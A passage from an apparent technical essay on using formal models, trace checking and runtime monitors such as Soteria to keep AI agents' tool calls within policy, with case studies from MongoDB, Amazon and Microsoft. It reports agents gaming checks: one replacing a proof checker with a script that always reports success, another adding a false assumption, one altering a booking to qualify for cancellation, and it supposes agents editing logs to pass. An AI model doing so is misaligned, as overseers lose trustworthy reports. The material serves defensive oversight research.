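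It is less clear how much harm the flaws caused. In a public review printed with the paper, David Wetherall points out that working systems must survive worse faults than the paper considers and may handle a broken ring in their own ways. Zave looked at the websites of ten Chord implementations and found no mention of which protocol version they used. In *How to Make Chord Correct*, Zave later presented a version that works under the original assumptions.

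### Bugs around verified code

Some developers prove properties of the running code as well as the design, so the proof no longer depends on a separate description of the program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code and ran it with simulated network and disk faults. Of the 16 bugs they found, none was in the protocols. Eleven involved the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

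Verdi's disk code had much the same flaw as the careless backup agent. The system regularly saves a snapshot of its state, but the unverified code erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The recovery code also treated any failure to open the snapshot file as a missing snapshot. After a temporary error, a server could therefore start up as if it had never executed any commands. An agent faces the same danger if a look-up tool returns an empty list when it should report an error.

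One of the specification bugs concerned requests that the network delivers twice, as sometimes happens. IronFleet's code recognised and ignored these duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. An application that relied on that result could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers did not consider the omission a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include executing each request only once, but they documented it in a comment.

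The tool bugs made the check's result unreliable. IronFleet's build tool misread the verifier's output and reported success whenever the underlying prover crashed. The released package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. With both faults, a program that asserted something false would have passed. In TLAPS-Bench, an agent produced the same effect on purpose by replacing the proof checker with a short script that always reported success. Another agent added a false assumption, from which any property follows.

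Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they looked for them specifically. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users. The result is still encouraging, because the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, leaving mistakes at the boundary of what they covered. For an agent, that boundary is the software that turns an approved request into a real operation.

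Fonseca and colleagues recommend *negative testing*, which means deliberately breaking a program and checking that verification then fails. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code, such as removing statements. It took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find changes that disabled duplicate handling and still passed verification.

The same idea works for a plan. Suppose the agent's clean-up keeps all of last week's snapshots. The overseer, or a program, could alter the plan to delete everything except the oldest verified snapshot. `SomeVerified` would still pass, which would show that the specification doesn't require a recent backup. Somebody has to recognise that the altered plan is bad, but that is usually easier than noticing a missing formula.

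### The stale check in the DynamoDB outage

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes how, in the October 2025 outage that Demirbas modelled, a safety check passed but its result was no longer true by the time it mattered. Before applying an address plan, a software worker checked once that the plan was newer than the one previously applied. It then updated the service's network names one by one, retrying whenever another worker was updating the same name. These updates normally finished quickly.

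On 19 October, one worker had unusually long delays and did not repeat its check when it reached DynamoDB's main name in the region. As in Demirbas's model, its outdated plan replaced the newest one, and another worker's clean-up then deleted the outdated plan. The deletion removed every address behind the name. It also stopped all the workers from applying later plans, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. They took a little over two and a half hours to restore the addresses.

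Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk, which Kazuya published as an automatically generated transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He said the team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but not of this system. The engineers had allowed for a worker installing a somewhat outdated plan, but had never imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately.

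After the outage, the team wrote a TLA+ model with an AI assistant's help, working from design documents and code comments. Checking the model confirmed that the original design was correct, but the code had departed from that design in small details over time. Howard thought a formal model at the start would not necessarily have helped. Demirbas's model of the same system contains the bug because it reconstructs what the software did. A check of the intended design can therefore correctly pass while a check of the actual behaviour correctly fails.

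Agents are especially likely to act on stale checks. A language model may take minutes to act after looking something up, and a person who has to approve the action may take until the next morning. The domain model should therefore keep the look-up and the action as separate steps.

### Which check reveals which error

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The violation needs more steps than the search covered | The 24-step run in Egalitarian Paxos | A deeper search, an attempted proof, or a replay of a run that somebody suggests |
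| The violation needs more objects | MongoDB's second router | Higher bounds or an attempted proof |
| The checker's reading of the specification hides a violation | Overlapping branches in Walgit | An attempted proof, or a second check with the branches reordered |
| The domain model leaves out an action | Failures in Chord's proof | Traces that contain the action, or a reviewer who knows the system |
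| The domain model merges separate steps | Looking up a snapshot and deleting it later | A more detailed domain model, or traces that record each step |
| The specification and the code share a mistake | The single ballot number in Egalitarian Paxos | A deep enough search or an attempted proof, but not conformance checking |
| The code departs from a sound design | DynamoDB's address system | Conformance checking, if the traces include the unusual timing |
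| A property is missing or too weak | Repeated requests in IronFleet | Negative testing or simulation, if somebody recognises the result as bad |
| A property requires the wrong thing | Leaders in the etcd Raft specification | A counterexample that somebody recognises as correct behaviour |
| The surrounding software breaks an assumption | Verdi's disk operations | Tests of the real software with simulated faults |
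| The tool wrongly reports success | IronFleet's build tool | A deliberately false property, which ought to fail |
| Engineers have no feasible way to model the problem | A clean-up that overloads the disks | None of the formal checks, only tests and monitoring of the real system |

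## Testing the model against the real system and keeping it current

A passing check of the snapshot specification is only useful if the company's database behaves as specified. Engineers test this by comparing the behaviours the specification permits with those the system produces. They can do this in two directions, as Davis (2025) explains in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*.

In *trace checking*, or trace validation, engineers record what the real system does and test whether the specification permits it. In *test generation*, a program lists behaviours the specification permits, turns each into a test, and checks whether the real system can follow it and reach the same result.

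Trace checking finds system behaviour that the specification leaves out, which is the more dangerous mismatch for an agent that needs permission to act. Test generation finds behaviour that the specification permits but the system can't produce. When each input has only one correct result, test generation can catch both kinds of mismatch, because any other result fails the test.

### Searching for a behaviour that fits the log

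*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) turns trace checking into a model-checking problem. A log passes if the specification permits at least one finite behaviour that fits it. If the log leaves out some values, a behaviour only has to match the recorded ones.

To look for one, TLC explores the specification with an extra variable that holds the current line of the log. An action can happen only if it matches that line. For the snapshots, the action for picking might become:

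```tla
TracePick ==
  /\ line <= Len(Log)
  /\ Log[line].event = "pick"
  /\ Pick(Log[line].deleter, Log[line].snapshot)  \* the original action
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

The log passes if a single behaviour matches every line, whereas SysMoBench tests each recorded step separately. If no behaviour does, TLC has no counterexample to show, but it can produce the longest behaviour that matches the start of the log. The engineer then examines the first line that behaviour doesn't match.

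This method still works when a log omits variables, but it can then accept a run that broke the rules. Suppose the database has two snapshots, A and B, and the log records only that a deleter picked A. `Pick` requires B to be verified. B's status isn't in the log, so TLC tries every possible starting state, finds one in which B is verified, and accepts the log. If B was unverified and the deleter skipped its check, TLC will miss the error. Recording the statuses in the log and adding `/\ status' = Log[line].status` to `TracePick` would make TLC reject that run.

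Missing information in the log also makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues tested this on two-phase commit, a protocol in which several participants agree whether to complete a transaction. For a run with 12 participants and 73 log entries, TLC explored 74 states when the log recorded every variable and event. When the log recorded only event names, TLC explored 2.5 million. A depth-first search, which follows one candidate behaviour as far as it can before trying another, reduced this to about 27,000.

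A log that contains only event names can be enough to reveal a serious mistake. One version of the program counted "prepared" messages without recording who had sent them, so if a participant sent its message twice, the program could complete the transaction before every participant was ready. TLC found this mistake from such a log in less than a minute.

A mismatch between the program and the specification doesn't show which one is wrong. Cirstea and colleagues also tested a program that detects when a group of computers has finished its work. The program let a computer send itself a message, which the specification forbade, and changing either one would have resolved the mismatch. The program also kept passing messages around after the work was done, which was a bug in the program. Other mismatches arise when the program takes two steps to do what the specification treats as one, or when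 the logging code is wrong.

A pass covers only the runs in the log. *Trace Validation* (Kuppe, 2024) argues that this need not be a serious limitation if the runs are varied enough. The runs in an agent's everyday logs may not be.

### Why trace checking failed at MongoDB

In 2020, MongoDB's engineers wanted to check the traces from all their tests against all their TLA+ specifications whenever someone changed the code. They started with one 345-line specification of how a group of database servers learns which changes a majority of them have copied. Two engineers tried to check traces against it for ten weeks before giving up (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020, *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*).

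Recording the traces was the hardest part. Each log entry had to show a server's whole state at one moment, but a MongoDB server runs many threads, which use locks to avoid interfering with one another. The logging code had to acquire several locks in the right order without letting other servers see the change too early. Getting this right took about a month.

The specification also left out too much detail about elections. It assumed that the old leader steps down the instant a new one takes over, but in the real system two leaders can briefly coexist. It gave the whole group a single election number, although servers learn of a new election at different times. These simplifications had been reasonable, because the specification wasn't about elections, but they made traces of correct behaviour fail.

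Davis and colleagues had four ways to deal with a mismatch:

1. Fix the software.
2. Avoid the behaviour in tests.
3. Change the specification.
4. Edit the log so that it looks as if the software had followed the specification.

The engineers used all but the first. For example, a new server copies only recent entries from the leader's log, but the specification had it copy everything, so a script filled in the missing entries. The engineers worried that a mistake in this script could hide a bug in the database. One randomised test hit a known bug after four steps, leaving the other 2,683 unchecked, so they changed the test to avoid that bug.

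By the end they had added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines. The number of states had grown from about 42,000 to 371,000, and the time to check them from two seconds to 14 minutes. They had tried five handwritten tests, and one passed. Davis later wrote that the traces never matched. They expected the next specification to take almost as much work as the first, because it would need different variables, logging and scripts.

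Cirstea and colleagues attribute some of these difficulties to not letting TLC infer the missing values or combine several actions into one step. Davis writes that the team knew in 2020 that TLC could fill in values, but feared this would let bugs through. The example with snapshot B shows that this concern was reasonable.

### Why test generation succeeded at MongoDB

The company's other experiment was on Realm Sync, a product it has since discontinued, which let people edit data on their phones while offline. When a phone reconnected, the software merged its changes with everyone else's. The phones ran a C++ version of the merging rules, and the company was rewriting the server in Go. If the C++ and Go versions merged conflicting changes differently, people would end up with different data.

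Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the most complicated part, the rules for editing lists, from about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+. During the translation, TLC crashed on a case where one person swaps two items while another moves one. The cause was a real bug that made the C++ code call itself forever, and years of randomised testing had missed it. The company dropped the swap operation.

TLC then listed every way three people could each make one edit to a list of three items, and a short program turned each case into a test. In a simplified case with two people, the list starts as {1, 2, 3}. One person changes the third item to 4 while the other removes the second item, and both should end up with {1, 4}.

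| Tests of the C++ merging rules | Share of the code's branches that ran |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 21% |
| About 8 million random runs | 92% |
| 4,913 generated tests | 100% |

The C++ code passed all the generated tests, and the project took one engineer four weeks. It was much easier than the trace-checking project because the merging rules are self-contained and always give the same result for the same input. It also helped that Hirschhorn had copied the specification from the code, so the two matched closely. But if the code doesn't do what users want, the specification won't either, and every test will still pass. Identical data for everyone doesn't show that the rules are right, since rules that emptied the list after every conflict would also produce it.

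Generating tests is harder when timing affects the result, because the tester has to control the order of events. Davis mentions newer tools that can control it, such as SandTable, which forces a program through a chosen behaviour by intercepting its requests to the operating system. An agent should run generated tests only on a copy of the system, since some of them will delete things.

By 2025, Davis still considered trace checking worthwhile, but this time he would make the specification and the software agree from the start, fix each mismatch immediately, and model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. An agent's tool calls are easy to observe because they are already messages that software can record. The actions of other people and programs are harder to capture, so the overseer may need the database's audit log.

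### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft's engineers solved a similar problem for the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for cloud services that need tamper-proof records. Its servers agree on those records through a heavily modified version of Raft. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) describes how the team wrote a TLA+ specification of this existing protocol and then used traces to make the two match.

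The team already had 13 scenario tests that ran the servers through elections, changes of membership and network faults in a controlled order. Adding 15 log statements and adapting the test software took about a day. Getting most of the traces to pass took about two engineer-months, some of it spent adding features to TLC. The wider project found six serious bugs in the protocol:

| What the software could do wrong | How the team found it |
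|---|---|
| Elect a leader without a majority in both the old and the new group of servers | Model checking for 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| Treat entries from an earlier leader as final too soon | Comparing the specification with the code by hand |
| Treat entries as final after a follower had rejected a message | Trace checking, then random runs of the specification |
| Erase final entries from a follower's log | Trace checking |
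| Acknowledge entries that might conflict with the leader's | Trace checking, while investigating the previous bug |
| Switch off a departing server too early, so that the group could get stuck | Random runs, after the team made the specification and tests more realistic |

The third case involves a number that the leader keeps for each follower, recording how much of the log that follower is known to have. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected a message, but a trace showed that the real software could lower it. The engineers changed one line of the specification to allow this and ran TLC again. It found a sequence of 34 states in which the protocol broke one of its main safety properties. The engineers turned the sequence into a test, and the real software failed in the same way.

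Trace checking exposed the mismatch, but only the second run of TLC showed that it was dangerous. If the engineers had edited the log to hide the mismatch, they would have missed the bug.

The fourth bug had already occurred during existing tests, which passed because none of their assertions checked for it. Trace checking compares every recorded state with the specification, so it can catch a bug that no tester thought to check for. The team's first fix for the second bug passed every test, including a new one written for that bug. Months later, the engineers had to describe the relevant part more accurately for trace checking, and random runs of the new specification showed that the fix was unsafe.

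According to Kuppe, about a dozen runs were enough to find two significant data-loss problems. These runs were carefully chosen and included deliberate faults, so a dozen ordinary runs might have found nothing.

Before this work, the people who wrote the specification and the people who wrote the software had different ideas of how the protocol worked. The team had been repairing safety problems that existed only in the specification, while the software contained others that checking the specification could not find. Trace checking now runs automatically as the code changes. A second specification, which describes what the service's customers can observe, took only about one engineer-week to connect to the software, because it was simpler, the tools already existed, and the engineers could get the traces through the service's public interface. MongoDB's estimate that every new specification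 would take about as much work as the first doesn't hold everywhere.

### TraceLink

Much of the work in these projects went into logging and matching log entries to actions. *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs* (Hackett and Beschastnikh, 2025) automates both with a tool called TraceLink. TraceLink works with PGo, a compiler that turns one description of a system into a TLA+ specification and a working program. Because both come from the same source, TraceLink can add the logging and write the trace specification itself, and the user only has to run one extra command. At Hackett and Beschastnikh's request, Cirstea's team connected a small lock service to its specification by hand, which took two hours.

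TraceLink also has to handle logs from several machines, which may not show which event happened first. MongoDB's engineers avoided this problem by running all the servers on one machine and waiting for the next millisecond before each log entry. TraceLink instead gives each entry a *vector clock*, a set of counters that shows which events must have come earlier. If the counters don't determine the order of two events, either could have come first. Checking every possible order was too slow, and one attempt with three servers hadn't finished after 12 hours. TraceLink therefore follows a single order, but at each point it can also test whether the specification permits every other event that could have come next.

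TraceLink found nine faults, even though the programs and specifications it compared came from the same source. Six were wrong assumptions in the specifications. For example, a database's specification assumed that servers always detect correctly whether another server has failed, and that they either always or never notice when a leader stops responding. Two faults were in TraceLink's own logging. The last was in the compiler, which swapped the two inputs of an operator. The specification's author had also written them in the wrong order, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the program worked by accident. Correcting the specifications didn't change the result of any model check, so none of the wrong assumptions had caused the checks to miss a violation.

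The researchers also measured how often a trace reveals a known fault. With one database server, the simpler version of the method caught the fault in a third of its attempts. With three servers, it caught the fault in 65 percent of attempts, and in 87 percent when the test also made servers fail. An overseer should therefore see several traces, including some with server failures, before trusting a pass.

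TraceLink works only for programs built with PGo, which rules out most of the systems that agents use today. It also can't detect problems that the specification doesn't describe. For example, if a badly chosen timeout makes a server constantly restart its recovery procedure, the trace still passes because the specification permits each restart, even though the server does no useful work.

### When the software changes

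All these methods compare a specification with one version of the software. *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation* (2020), a short account of the MongoDB experiments, argues for testing continuously because later changes may mean the specification and the software stop matching, even if they agreed at first.

Code can quickly diverge from its specification. *Yet more code conformance checking* (Maric, 2025) describes using TLA+ to look for *reentrancy* bugs on the Internet Computer, a platform that runs programs on a blockchain. In a reentrancy bug, a program pauses to wait for a reply, handles another request in the meantime, and then continues as if nothing had changed. One such bug, in a program that handles a form of Bitcoin, could have cost millions. The engineers fixed it, TLC passed the corrected specification, and Maric reviewed the specification with the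 lead engineer. About two weeks later, someone adding a new feature accidentally reintroduced a variant of the bug. The specification hadn't changed, so it would still have passed. A manual security review caught the bug at the last minute.

Maric then added logging that runs during tests and compares each recorded step with the specification. Unlike the search described earlier, this check takes the recorded state before each step as given, so it can ignore the steps of other programs and work with tests that start in the middle of a process. However, it doesn't establish whether the real system could have reached that state. It is also slow, because Apalache restarts for every step. Maric calls the approach "best-effort", and it covers only behaviour that some test exercises. According to ACM Queue, Amazon's PObserve tool checks logs from both tests and live systems against specifications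 written in the P language.

### Keeping the specification beside the code

Another way to limit drift is to make the specification part of the software project, so that programmers have to update it as they work. Amazon did this for ShardStore, a program of more than 40,000 lines that stores customers' data on disks for its S3 service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team first wrote models in Alloy and in the language of SPIN, another model checker. After discussing who would maintain them, the team switched to *reference models*, small programs written in Rust, the same language as ShardStore.

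A reference model does the same job as the real component but much more simply. Amazon's ShardStore finds data through a complicated structure spread across the disk, while its reference model uses an ordinary lookup table in memory. Tests apply the same random sequence of operations to both and compare the results. Amazon runs tens of millions of these sequences before each release. When a test fails, a tool shortens the sequence, in one case from 61 operations to six.

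The programmers also use the reference models as stand-ins for real components in other tests. If they change a component and forget to update its reference model, the project may not build. This gives them a reason to keep the models current, and they soon took over most of the maintenance from the formal-methods experts. The reference models total only 450 lines.

Together with related checks of crashes and concurrency, this work stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so even simple models kept beside the code need testing. The tests also missed a bug they should have caught, which a reviewer found in the code that handles data missing from a newly added cache. A cache keeps recently used data in memory, and the tests made this one so large that the code with the bug hardly ever ran. Bornholt and colleagues now track which parts of the code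 the tests reach.

The drawback of Amazon's choice is that a reference model mainly shows whether the real component gives the right results, whereas Alloy and similar languages come with tools that search for violations of a property. An agent's overseer couldn't tell from a look-up table alone whether any sequence of deletions can destroy the last verified snapshot. A company could keep both kinds of model, but then it would have to keep them consistent with each other.

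### Letting agents update the specification

Agents might remove much of this work. *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development* (2026) comes from an engineer who leads teams building large distributed systems that must not fail. In these teams, agents write all the specification documents, including the Alloy models. Each software change starts with a proposed change to the specification. The agents then update the code, tests, documents and models together, and people review the evidence at the end.

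A reader objected that models are documentation kept apart from the code and tend to diverge from it. The engineer replied that divergence "isn't a problem in practice" because every change includes all the parts. The engineer also reports that Alloy finds defects in the specifications, which improves the resulting systems, but that adding Alloy has not measurably affected the quality of the code that agents generate.

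This is one practitioner's account, without published data. People neglected to update specifications mainly because it took so much work, and agents plausibly reduce that work a lot. But updating the code and the specification together doesn't ensure that they agree, or that either is right. The teams also run executable models alongside the software and compare their results, much as Amazon does, and they did this before they used language models. That comparison may explain much of their success.

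The process also covers only changes that the teams make themselves. An agent that looks after a database usually has no control over its vendor, the administrator who changes a setting, or another team that adds a nightly job.

### When an agent should check again

The Internet Computer's bug returned within about two weeks, so a monthly review could easily have missed it. Repeating the comparison whenever the software, its settings, the tools or the list of programs with access changes makes more sense. An agent can't rely on hearing about every change, so before an irreversible action it should compare the current versions and permissions with those in force at the last successful comparison, and check the most recent log. Checking a log need not take long. Howard and colleagues cut one trace check from about an hour to less than a second by using depth-first search, and TraceLink took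 about five and a half minutes for a run of some 20,000 steps.

The results of the agent's own tool calls are also evidence of whether the model matches the system. Suppose the agent verified Tuesday's snapshot yesterday, and today the database lists it as unverified. No action in the domain model can cause that, so the agent should stop deleting snapshots and find out why. The log may be wrong, a disk may have failed, or a recent update may have started to cancel old verifications.

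If the last explanation is right, the agent should add an action that turns a verified snapshot into an unverified one and rerun the model checker with the same properties. `SomeVerified` will now fail even with the repaired deletion rule, because the new action could make the only verified snapshot unverified. The overseer then has to decide what to do. If at most one snapshot can lose its status before somebody verifies it again, always keeping two verified snapshots would be enough.

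An agent might take a shortcut by ignoring the unexpected entry or correcting it in the log, as the engineers at MongoDB sometimes did. It might also make the domain model so permissive that any log passes. The overseer should be able to see the original observation, the agent's explanation and the change to the domain model. The agent should not be able to alter the recorded log.

### Why a stale model can be worse than none

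Suppose a database update saves space by storing each new snapshot as a list of changes since the previous one. Restoring Tuesday's snapshot now requires Monday's, but the domain model still treats them as independent. The model checker therefore passes a plan to delete Monday's snapshot, and a runtime monitor that uses the same specification allows the call. The deletion leaves neither snapshot usable. Old logs would not have revealed the problem if nobody had deleted a snapshot since the update, and even a log recorded after the deletion might still list Tuesday's snapshot as verified. A generated test on a copy of the database would reveal it if the test deleted Monday's snapshot and then tried to restore Tuesday's.

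Without a domain model, a careful overseer might have asked for a trial restore before approving the deletion, but a passing check can make that seem unnecessary. A stale domain model does the most harm when people drop other precautions because of it. The Internet Computer's engineers avoided a serious mistake because they had kept their manual review. An agent's report of a passing check should therefore include the version of the system it applies to and the date of the last successful comparison between the model and the system, and the permission to act should lapse when that version changes.

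## Holding the agent to the checked model

A checked specification offers no protection if the agent can ignore it. A language model that has written a sound plan for clearing out old snapshots may still call the deletion tool too early, because it makes a new decision at each call. A runtime monitor outside the language model therefore has to block calls that violate the specification. The fullest test of this approach so far is of Soteria, the system from He and colleagues that verifies a plan and then monitors the calls.

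Soteria uses tool contracts instead of a separate domain model of an airline's or a shop's database. Each postcondition specifies what the verifier may assume about a tool's result. The properties are formulas over the trace, such as the rule that a check must come before a deletion. The language model writes the plan in a small programming language designed for the purpose.

### Plans as guarded state machines

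A plan consists of states joined by transitions. A transition makes at most one tool call, stores the result in a variable and moves the plan to another state. When a state has several outgoing transitions, each has a *guard*, a condition on the stored variables that must hold for the plan to take that transition. A plan ends either in an accepting state, which means the task is done, or in a halting state, which means the plan can't safely continue.

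Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may do so only if no flight on the reservation has departed and the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The language model writes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
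| Check rules | None | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan applies the 24-hour rule but never checks whether a flight has departed. The cancellation tool would not catch the omission, because it cancels reservations without applying the policy.

### What Dafny proves

Soteria translates the plan, the contracts and the formulas into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. For each state s, the translation builds a condition Σ(s) describing every combination of values the plan's variables could have in s. Each transition adds its guard and the postcondition of its tool call. If two transitions lead to the same state, Σ allows for either. In the example, Σ(Cancel) contains the postconditions of the first two tool calls and the condition hours ≤ 24.

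Dafny then tries to prove three things:

1. *Every tool call meets its precondition.* If a call has precondition P and its transition has guard g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
2. *The plan can't get stuck.* Every state must be reachable, and in every case at least one guard must hold. The guards "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" together cover all cases.
3. *Every formula holds when the plan ends*, whether it ends in an accepting or a halting state.

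To test the formulas, the translation keeps a log for each tool they mention. Each entry records a step number, the inputs and the result. The translation also tracks which tool results each variable depends on, which it needs for rules such as the one about refund amounts. If C is the log of cancellations and F is the log of flown-flight checks, the missing rule becomes

∀ i < |C|. ∃ j < |F|. F[j].step < C[i].step ∧ F[j].reservation = C[i].reservation ∧ F[j].result = true

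A result of "true" means that no flight has departed. On the path that cancels the reservation, C has one entry and F has none, so no suitable j exists and the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the language model. If the plan made the missing call but ignored its result, the proof would still fail, because the result might be false.

This is a proof, so it needs no bound on the number of reservations, dates or customers. It covers every result that the contracts allow. Dafny can attempt it without help because Soteria rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state. A loop-free plan has finitely many paths, so nobody has to find an inductive invariant, the step at which many of the agents in TLAPS-Bench failed. But this also means a plan can't keep retrying a copy until it succeeds. Dafny also has only ten seconds per state, so it may fail to prove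 something true.

The proof covers only the agent's own calls and assumes that the contracts are accurate. The flown-flight rule requires an earlier check but doesn't limit how old that check can be. If a flight departs while the customer is still deciding, the cancellation still satisfies the formula. The nightly job creates the same problem for the snapshots, and only a one-step deletion tool like `CheckAndDelete` solves it.

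### From rejection to a corrected run

After a rejection, the language model revises the plan and Dafny checks it again, up to eight times in the main experiments. A library of *sub-plans*, which Soteria has already verified, covers standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool and rely on its contract. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

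If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the one with the most proved and warns the language model about what remains unproved. An overseer therefore can't assume that a plan passed just because the agent started work.

Soteria can enforce a plan in two ways. In *strict mode*, the agent can make only the calls that the plan permits in its current state, and only a fully verified plan can run. He and colleagues trace the repaired cancellation plan in this mode:

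| Language model's request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fetch the reservation | Soteria allows it |
| Cancel the reservation | Soteria blocks it, because the plan permits only the flown-flight check at this point |
| Check for departed flights | Soteria allows it, and no flight has departed |
| Compute the hours since booking | Soteria allows it, and the answer is 12 |
| Cancel the reservation | Soteria allows it, because 12 ≤ 24 |
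| Any further call | Soteria ignores it, because the plan has ended |

In *guided mode*, the language model receives a flowchart of the remaining steps but may request any tool. A runtime monitor enforces the formulas by adding each proposed call to the trace so far and testing the relevant formulas on the actual values. The early cancellation would break the flown-flight rule, so the monitor blocks it and returns a message naming the check to make first. Testing a call takes very little time because the monitor doesn't have to prove anything about other possible runs.

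After each call, the monitor runs a small conformance check to see whether the result satisfies the tool's postcondition. If it doesn't, the monitor stops the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

Guided mode suits conversations better. If the customer also asks about another reservation, strict mode blocks the harmless look-up and guided mode allows it.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can only check such a rule at the end, because the read hasn't happened yet when the agent proposes the write. Verifying the plan first is more useful here, since it shows before the write whether every path to success includes the read.

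### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They also tested it on 43 Toolathlon tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands. Preparing the 24 to 41 formulas for each benchmark took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts.

The alternatives were an agent with no guardrail, a language-model judge (NeMo Guardrails) and two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). Every agent had the written policy in its instructions. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a formula.

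| Benchmark | Language model | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 60% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 62% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 35% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
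| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 46% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 56% | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 90% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2% | 12% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 16% | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 9% | $0.34 | $0.08 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 19% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

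Soteria had no violations in any row, and its success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative. On the airline and retail tasks, it cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as no guardrail, because the language model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Soteria was cheaper on the Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan.

On Toolathlon, success rates rose with Soteria, but some models completed fewer tasks overall. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent of the tasks but broke a rule in more than half of those. With Soteria, it completed only 19 percent, all within the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 16 to 9 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed the same and Gemini's rose slightly. The drop for Opus amounts to about five of the 43 tasks, a loss that an organization may accept if it cares about these rules.

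### What "zero violations" means

The same formulas define violations and determine what the monitor blocks, so a perfect score mainly shows that the monitor works as designed. He and colleagues also corrected and added formulas while auditing these results, so the tasks used to test the formulas had also helped shape them.

An agent could score 100 percent and still overpay for every delayed flight. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula in the published list accepts either amount in either case.

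In one airline run without a guardrail, the agent changed a booking so that it would qualify for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. None of the 24 airline formulas appears to forbid it, as long as the agent looks up the changed booking and checks for flown flights before cancelling.

Raw completion is better evidence, because the benchmark measures it without using the formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 54 percent of the retail tasks with no guardrail and 90 percent with Soteria. Without a plan, it often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that called for one, but in all of them with Soteria. Raw completion didn't always improve, though. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60 percent of the airline tasks with either Soteria or AgentSpec.

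### How much checking the plan contributed

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
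| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan barely reduced violations, probably because the language model could still depart from it. The monitor eliminated the remaining violations without lowering raw completion, which stayed at 62 percent for Gemini and rose from 54 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Many blocked agents must have found a permitted way to complete the task.

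The table has no row for the monitor without a plan, the comparison an overseer most needs. A monitor that blocks every violating call should prevent violations whether or not a plan exists. The plan is therefore worth adding only if it helps agents finish their tasks, and the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which monitors without a plan, using rules that He and colleagues translated from their own formulas. It still let through between 7 and 21 violations on the airline tasks, so it can't have enforced quite the same rules.

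The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but with three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. For this language model, the evidence that Soteria commits fewer violations than AgentSpec is much stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks.

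### The "verifier tax"

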